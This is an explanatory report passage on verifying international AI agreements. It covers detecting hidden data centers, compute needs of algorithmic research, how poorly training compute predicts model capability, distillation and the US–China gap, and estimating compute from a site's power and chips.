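
The percentages alone don't separate the two larger sizes, because cooling towers on smaller buildings are about as common as chillers on commercial buildings in general. The 10-megawatt site stands out because its cooling equipment is so large for the building. An analyst or program therefore has to compare the size of the equipment with the size of the building, because finding a cooling tower isn't enough.

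Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 how many data centers of different sizes exist worldwide, including those that don't run AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use these estimates to show how many data centers a search would have to consider.

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Data centers worldwide with at least that power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 |
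| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | No direct estimate, at most about 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The first range is a 70 percent confidence interval. It is probably too low, because the survey missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. For the middle row, Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of 1,325 to 30,000, but the lower end should strictly be 335, because there could be that few above 10 megawatts. The table leaves out buildings that resemble data centers. At 100 kilowatts, these include millions of mid-size businesses in the United States that have refrigeration or operate around the clock.

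Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so each of the several hundred or more large sites would need checking by other means. Infrared images could show whether a site is in use, because constantly running chips keep it within a narrow temperature range all day.

Size isn't a perfect guide to visibility above 10 megawatts either. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. That many chips probably need more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in the same space.

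The limit is also better measured in megawatts than in chips. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 946 megawatts, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt, so ten megawatts of the same hardware would provide almost 12,000. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit into a site too small to find reliably. The present limit is more than 600 times the size of the 16-chip cluster that Scher and colleagues would bring under control.

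### Other ways to find a site

Electricity records can reveal data centers that images miss. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night. A utility would certainly notice a 10-megawatt load, but the load could also come from a smelter, paper mill, chemical plant or large hospital. Cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the US government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Likely explanations for a 1-megawatt load include hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. Outsiders also need the utility's cooperation or another way to obtain its records. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

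Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so that combining them narrows the search more than either could alone. If images missed 30 percent of sites and power records independently missed 40 percent, both would miss only 12 percent. The assumption is doubtful for small sites. Small size reduces both a data center's cooling and its electricity bill, so a site that one method misses is more likely to be missed by the other.

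Larger facilities can go undetected if they are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although they consider the upper end of that range difficult to hide.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the search for hidden data centers from checks on declared ones, and gives satellite images only a supporting role in the search. It relies more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work, which don't depend on a building's appearance. It calls the effectiveness of all three unclear, partly because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A small site also has fewer employees who might report it.

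Chip records also limit how large a hidden cluster could be: if about a million chips are unaccounted for, no hidden cluster can contain more than that. That limit alone is not very reassuring, since a million H100-equivalents is close to the size of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center by computing power. Satellite images make a hidden site of that size very unlikely, because it would need hundreds of megawatts of power and cooling. But they reveal little about whether the missing chips are spread across many small sites. Finding that out would require better chip records.

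## Why is AI research hard to see although it comes early in the pipeline?

Algorithms and data are an exception to the claim that later stages of the pipeline are harder to see. They come before training, but research on them is hard to see because it happens in people's heads, in code and in experiments that may need only a few chips.

Better methods can also replace a lot of hardware. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If they are roughly right, an inspector who compared only the two companies' chip-hours would have thought Meta was far ahead.

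### How much hardware does a new idea need?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with the MIRI draft's ban on some kinds of AI research. One starting point is an estimate by Scher's MIRI colleague Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with eight H100 chips, or with about 10^21 FLOP.

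Eight H100s need about 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what a data center must draw for satellites to find it reliably. The MIRI draft would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had built into these models or their predecessors. From the paper that introduced each one, he added up the compute for every model trained and recorded the speed of the hardware. Google developed the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in experiments on eight older chips that together run at less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Those experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about eleven hours at full speed.

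Different innovations fall within the two limits, eight chips and 10^21 FLOP. In Barnett's list, 18 of the 36 innovations took at most 10^21 FLOP. Nine of those took a negligible amount, but most of the nine are ways of splitting a training run across many chips, and testing them takes a lot of hardware. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, of which 13 or 14 stayed within eight H100s. Most of the innovations without hardware figures took more than 10^22 FLOP, so their developers probably used more than eight chips. Only ten to twelve of the 36 stayed within both limits.

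Running chips for longer can make up for some of the missing hardware. Eight H100s running at full speed perform 10^21 operations in a day and a half and 2.5 × 10^23 in a year, which is more than the experiments behind 35 of the 36 innovations took. Longer runs don't help anyone test how thousands of chips work together, but someone with eight chips has little use for such tests.

Barnett's method misses the cost of failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and of large-scale confirmation, which often comes later from other teams. His list also excludes innovations inside closed models and improvements to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

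The missing costs could be large. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training of released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work.

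Barnett also points out an error in the other direction. Leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to economize, so they may have used more than they needed.

The experiments in Barnett's data used roughly twice as much hardware each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will be developed on a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. That is more than 60 times the MIRI draft's limit, but the cluster would draw about 1 megawatt and would still look like a hospital or a supermarket from above.

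### Do the best ideas need large experiments?

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute individual innovations save and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. They describe the gain from a new method as a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with

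C / f(C)

If f is constant, small and large developers benefit equally. If f rises with C, large developers benefit more, and a small experiment understates the method's benefit to them.

The team removed innovations from small language models and measured how much more training compute the models then needed to reach the same error. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every scale tested. By contrast, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

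Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The Transformer accounted for 352-fold, and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, for another 3.7-fold. Because gains multiply, the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88 percent of the total.

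Scher concludes that researchers who want to confirm such ideas need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. Chinchilla scaling supports this conclusion, because earlier researchers had got the scaling rule wrong, partly because their models were too small. Barnett estimates that the experiments that corrected it took about 10^23 FLOP, which eight H100s running at full speed would take five months to perform.

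The Transformer is the most scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues found, but its inventors needed very little hardware to discover it because it already beat the LSTM in small models. An outsider would have had little chance of noticing the discovery, but a much better chance of noticing the large training runs that later used it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In Patel's interview *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2025), Dean said that Google tests ideas at small scale, then at medium scale, and runs larger experiments on those that succeed. Shazeer, his colleague, guessed that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has a 2 percent chance of working.

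Dean also recommended testing ideas on problems a thousandth of full size. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, each test would use 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about 28 hours. Tests at that scale would be hard to run on eight chips but too small to identify from satellite images. The need to scale up therefore helps inspectors with good chip records more than it helps analysts with only satellite images.

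It is uncertain how far this need protects an agreement. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 10^17, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to get their figures for 2023. Epoch AI considers this a reason for caution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that methods depend on scale partly because researchers expected ever larger runs and developed methods to suit them. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might find methods that make better use of small runs.

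Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes real innovations by laboratories with less compute, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory. But Barnett estimates that DeepSeek's experiments on it used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, over 150 times the 10^21 level. A laboratory can have little compute by industry standards and still have far more than eight chips.

Better data may be easier to develop out of sight. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of data and model design from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, which takes one H100 about three hours, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in larger models, and they credit research on model design mainly with making larger runs possible.

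### What changes when AI systems do the research?

Frontier AI research currently needs people with rare skills. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of them, few enough for governments to know who many of them are. These researchers may report a secret project, or inspectors may interview them. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

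If AI systems take over AI research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it. Scher argues that research would then need only compute, whereas it now also needs experts. Copies of a model are also much harder to find than researchers, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

Automating research also creates evidence, because a model's reasoning, code and experiments all pass through chips, where the operator can log them. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Automated researchers would probably also run more experiments, which would take more computing time. Dean hopes that automation could make the search for ideas a hundred times faster, although Shazeer expects experiments at the largest scale to take as long as before.

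Inspectors can read these logs only on chips they know about, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Automating research would therefore make it easier to check at declared sites but harder to detect at secret ones. A secret project would still need the weights of a model good enough to do the research, so a ban would be harder to enforce if such weights were stolen or published.

### How could inspectors check a ban on research?

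Scher lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target. Five of them, including all three that limit the spread of AI, prevent violations or encourage compliance but don't directly check whether parties comply.

| Target | Number | Examples | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | None for intelligence gathering, the host country's consent for international interviews and searches |
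| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, auditors on site, records on request | Cooperation from the organization or its chip suppliers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models are doing | Cooperation from the chips' owner |
| Spread of AI capabilities | 3 | Protection of weights, algorithms and data | Mostly enforcement by each government at home |

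Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and governments could start using both now. For declared organizations, he favors automated review of code and model activity, which could flag violations without showing company secrets to human inspectors. Both kinds of review still need development, and inspectors would have to be sure the organization had submitted everything.

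Inspectors could also look for the results of research they missed. A secret project might develop a better training method on a small cluster and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Scher suggests reviewing all training on monitored clusters for methods that are new and relevant to frontier AI. The review would miss a project that also trained its models in secret, but under most plausible agreements the largest data centers would be monitored.

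Inspectors could find another clue by testing models, if they had access to them. If an agreement holds compute constant and models still improve sharply, someone may have found better methods or data. Scher considers unexpected test results grounds for further investigation, not proof of a violation.

### Physical size and publicity

Research is hard to see more because of its small physical scale than because of its position in the pipeline. Scher observes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A chip factory is easy to see because it is enormous. A cluster of eight chips comes later in the pipeline but is nearly invisible, as is the research done on it.

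Publication can make research and model weights visible even though they have no physical size. When Google's researchers published the Transformer, anyone could read how it worked. Anyone can also download and test a model once its developer publishes the weights, which come near the end of the pipeline. Barnett could estimate the compute behind 36 innovations only because their developers had published papers. Companies can also keep discoveries to themselves, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out, and outsiders may then not know that a discovery exists.

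Developers can stop publishing much more easily than they can shrink a data center. The International Atomic Energy Agency studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. He expects this to catch people who break the rules openly, perhaps in protest. A government running a secret project would not publish its results, so under a research ban, the literature would be least informative about the projects other governments most want to find.

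## How much does training compute say about what a model can do?

An agreement that counts compute depends on the link between compute and what models can do. That link is reliable mainly among models built at about the same time with similar methods. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from half a year earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 1 percent as much compute.

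### Why more compute makes a better model

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text, comparing the guess with the real text and adjusting its weights. The scaling laws that Sastry and colleagues cited describe how the average error L falls as training compute F grows, and they have roughly the form

L ≈ a × F^(−β)

where a and β are constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remainder by 11 percent again. A developer can fit the curve cheaply and forecast the error of a much larger run before paying for it.

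A model needs grammar, facts and some reasoning to predict text well, so models with lower prediction error also tend to do better on tests of those skills, though less predictably. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe performance as rising with compute "with occasional surprising leaps". The constants relating compute to prediction error also change with better data or a better model design.

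### What the scores show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI publishes these scores alongside its estimates of training compute. These eight models illustrate the scatter in the relationship between the two.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
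|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
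| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much training compute and scored 9 points higher. Compute predicts the higher scorer here because the models came from the same developer at nearly the same time. It fails across dates. GPT-4, for example, used more than three times the compute of Kimi K2.5 but scored 22 points lower. It can also fail across developers. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used about seven times as much compute and scored slightly lower.

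The two largest compute figures in the table are the two that Epoch AI labels speculative, so comparisons that depend on them could change. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, so people without inside information can't test how compute relates to capability in the models that matter most to an agreement.

A single score also hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led by three points on software engineering. A government that could perfectly forecast the overall score still wouldn't know which of the two models was better at the skill it was worried about.

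### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

The same amount of training compute produces a more capable model as methods and data improve. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold to about sixtyfold, and much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so their figure leaves out any gains from post-training.

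Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 is about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. It uses the index and treats a model's score S as

S = k × log10(F) + b

where k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. Epoch AI estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models, then used it to work out b for other models and see how fast b rose. If b rises by Δb points in a year, compute has become 10^(Δb/k) times as productive.

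The range is so wide because k is uncertain and appears in the exponent. Kimi K2.5 came out eight months after the updated DeepSeek-R1, used only slightly more compute, and scored six points higher. Based on the two OpenAI models, k seems to be about 8, which would make the gain between the two Chinese models about eightfold a year. The same scores would imply a hundredfold gain a year if k is 4, and a twofold gain a year if k is 16.

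The same month, a MIRI researcher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once someone has reached it. For each of several score levels, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for training compute. The median fall was sixteenfold per year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was nearly sixtyfold. His overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher, which implies a fall of about fortyfold a year.

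Catching up should be faster than advancing because followers know that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of better models. In its main estimate, Epoch AI excluded models it knew were distilled, while the MIRI researcher included them. His method also has biases. It selects the lowest compute figure at each level, so any figure that is too low by mistake pulls the line down. Newer models may do well partly because developers tuned them to the tests. Epoch AI tried a similar calculation, got results from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median near 10, and considered it unreliable.

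The choice between these figures depends on what a government wants to know. Suppose a given level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required falls three- to sixfold a year, a developer would need 1.7 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year. At the catch-up rates, it would need only 1.7 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which is too small for satellites to identify reliably, could perform that much computation in three to eleven weeks at full speed. The first range is the better guide to what a rival's largest run might produce, and the second is the better guide to how many other developers could soon match today's model.

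### GPT-5 and the move away from pretraining

Developers usually trained each new flagship model with more compute than the last, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 nonetheless took the lead on the index. An inspector who knew only the two compute totals would have expected it to be less capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought the drop in compute would probably not recur with GPT-6.

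Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. American companies now use more than half their computing resources for related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Inspectors could in principle include this compute in the total, but scaling laws for predicting text don't show how much capability it adds. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI judged in August 2025 that these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

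A model's capability also depends on the compute used to run it. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned at length and about 41 when it answered directly, although its training compute was the same. An agreement that counts only training compute would miss this difference, even though a user with more chips gets a more capable system.

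### How distillation breaks the link

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs and using them to train another. The second model gains some of the first one's skills without repeating the search that produced them, so its own training compute leaves out much of the compute behind its abilities.

Epoch AI argues that a technique narrows the gap between two developers only if it helps the one with little compute much more than the one with a lot. Distillation from a rival meets this condition because the leader has no better model to copy. The leader has to teach its model new skills through reinforcement learning, while followers can train on the results. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test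 rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Chinese companies have also collected outputs from American models on a large scale. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. By September it reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms over five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing its prompts. MiniMax targeted programming, and its campaign made up about 13 million of the 16 million interactions in the first report, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

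These counts come from a competitor and measure how much the companies collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help companies catch up faster but calls the impact of the reported campaigns very mixed. In April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Chan argued that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

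### Converting chips into months

The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ChinaTalk's summary, that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even after counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

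A simple model shows what these figures imply. Let R be the ratio of the two sides' compute, and let g be the factor by which the frontier's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, grows each year. If both sides have equally good methods and R stays constant, the side with less compute reaches any given level later by

months of lead = 12 × log(R) / log(g)

If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, then effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor g of 16^(12/13), or about 13, each year. If efficiency triples each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, compute in the largest runs would have to grow a little over fourfold a year. With Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain, it would have to grow a little over twofold. Half the lead corresponds to a fourfold difference in compute (the square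 root of 16), so distillation helps the Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their compute would. At the same rate, a laboratory that lost half its chips would fall back by a little over three months.

Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves an estimated lead of 6.5 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The closeness of the two figures is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because the inputs to the estimate are uncertain. The Institute for Progress based its distillation figure partly on DeepSeek's own experiments, and ChinaTalk describes the available evidence as scarce. The starting ratio of 16 is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio, but for the two countries as a whole. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing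 the Gap* (2025) put American capacity at 77 percent and Chinese capacity at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4.

The table shows the lead that compute alone would give, in months, for several ratios and growth rates.

| Compute ratio | Effective compute grows 5-fold a year | 13-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 6.4 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 16 | 21 | 13 | 10 |

With RAND's ratio and 13-fold growth, compute alone gives a lead of about nine months, so distillation would have to shorten it by only two months to produce the seven-month lag. With a ratio of 16 and slower growth, distillation would have to shorten the lead by more than a year. The seven-month lag is consistent with all of these assumptions, so it can't confirm the 6.5-month estimate by itself.

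Other writers convert a compute advantage into time differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows between three- and tenfold a year. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a fivefold advantage and expects China to be only three to six months behind, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. The estimate closest to the Institute for Progress's is from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who is quoted in Hindustan Times as estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation.

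Comparing GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5 gives a rough check on individual models. OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot, whose model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. At three- to sixfold a year, better methods would account for a factor of about 2 over that time. That leaves a factor of 5 to 7 for distillation, any advantage in Moonshot's methods, and errors in the two compute estimates. The Institute for Progress figure of 4 is close to that range, but one pair of models isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

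### How long is the lag?

The lag is hard to measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking. They also fluctuate, because developers release models every few weeks or months and a single release can open or close a gap.

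Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average and by 8 points on the index. It compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to four months or to more than eight, depending on which models are compared.

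NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. More recent reports suggest the gap may be wider or growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, describes a gap of three to six months that could grow to nine. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

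The recent widening could help test the Institute for Progress estimate. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects some distillers to find ways around them. If distillation is worth half the lead, the gap should grow toward a year as Chinese companies run out of recent material. Anthropic argues that closing off distillation and loopholes in chip controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would benefit from such a policy. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same period, so either change could explain a wider gap.

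The Institute for Progress figures imply that an inspector who judged a follower's model by its training compute could underestimate it by about a factor of four, even with a perfect record of every training run. This error arises only while the follower has a better model to copy. It would shrink if the leaders stopped making better models or kept their models' outputs from rivals.

### Are compute thresholds still useful?

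Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the compute thresholds governments had written were short-sighted and likely to fail at reducing risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a reasonable first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but they argued that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

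Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, make a similar case. Regulators can estimate compute before training starts and verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because only expensive runs reach it. Pistillo and colleagues concede that compute is not a precise indicator of harm and argue that a threshold should trigger further scrutiny.

Neither side claims that compute measures risk, but they disagree about how much a compute threshold misses. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hooker's view that compute ranks models poorly. The revoked US executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 would have fallen below it and Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, above it, although Epoch AI scores Grok 3 lower by 11 points. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, which would include GPT-4 from 2023 but miss Kimi K2.5.

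A compute threshold is better at identifying the first models to reach a new level of capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both led the index when they came out, and both used more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, where the laboratories have the most compute. Officials who examined every model above the European threshold would probably see each new capability when it first appeared, but they would miss many of the models that matched it some months later with less compute. That may be acceptable under an early-warning agreement, but it is a serious gap under a ban on a biological capability, because the tenth model with that capability is as dangerous as the first.

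Pistillo and colleagues want governments to update thresholds as technology changes, but whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its aim. A threshold meant to pick out only the leaders has to rise as the largest runs grow, while one meant to cover every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, when the EU adopted its act, has to fall. By the end of 2026, the 10^25 threshold would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 at Ho and colleagues' rate, about 10^23 at sixfold a year, and about 10^22 at the sixteenfold catch-up rate. The last figure is the bottom of the range that would be monitored under the MIRI draft, though it extrapolates from a trend between 2023 and 2025. Even the slowest rate would bring many more developers under the rule than its drafters had in mind.

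## How far can capability be inferred from a building?

A compute threshold is useful only if officials know how much compute a training run used. If the developer doesn't report it, an outsider can try to work it out from the data center by multiplying a chain of estimates:

E = P × a × e × s × t × A

Here P is the site's total power, and a is the fraction that reaches the computing equipment. The chips' type and rated speed determine e, the operations per second they perform per watt. One training run uses a share s of that capacity for a time t, while other users and projects use the rest. Multiplying these five terms gives training compute. Including A, the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, gives effective compute, E, which is the closest this method gets to capability.

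### From electricity to operations per second

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. It counts and measures the units and their fans, then compares them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and Epoch's model calculated that they provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The capacity listed in a permit was almost exactly the same.

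Where Epoch AI could check its model only against indirect figures, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on such figures, so the model may be less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of computing power in megawatts fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment can cause far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

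Other evidence can narrow the estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a machine-learning model to estimate missing power figures from floor area, climate and other features. Such a model would probably underestimate power at the newest sites if it was trained on older ones, because newer chips draw more power in the same space.

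Epoch AI puts a site's total power 20 to 50 percent above the power for its computing equipment, because of cooling and other overheads. An analyst who knows only the total can assume a ratio in the middle of that range and estimate the computing equipment's power to within about 12 percent.

The type of chip matters much more. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner has bought, allowing three months between sale and use. The table compares four sites, using Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 and its directory entries *Google Omaha* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

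| Site | Chips, as estimated | Megawatts for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 | 1.1 million | 1,160 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | Google | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

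Horinger has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its computing capacity. Epoch AI expects power at the Omaha site to rise by two thirds while computing capacity more than quadruples.

Guessing which chips a building holds is especially hard in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. If a site like VNET's held the same chips as Colossus 2 instead of Huawei chips, it would have about 260,000 H100-equivalents, twice the current estimate. The racks may also be partly empty. For a building under construction at Horinger, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill about 76 percent of the 100,000 chip slots, the reported occupancy rate in the surrounding district.

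Even when the chip is known, its speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI puts an H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs use. The chip does half as many on 16-bit numbers, the rate used in the earlier calculation of how much computing could be hidden at a site with 100,000 H100s. Rated speed is also a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's rated speed, but the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at answering users' queries.

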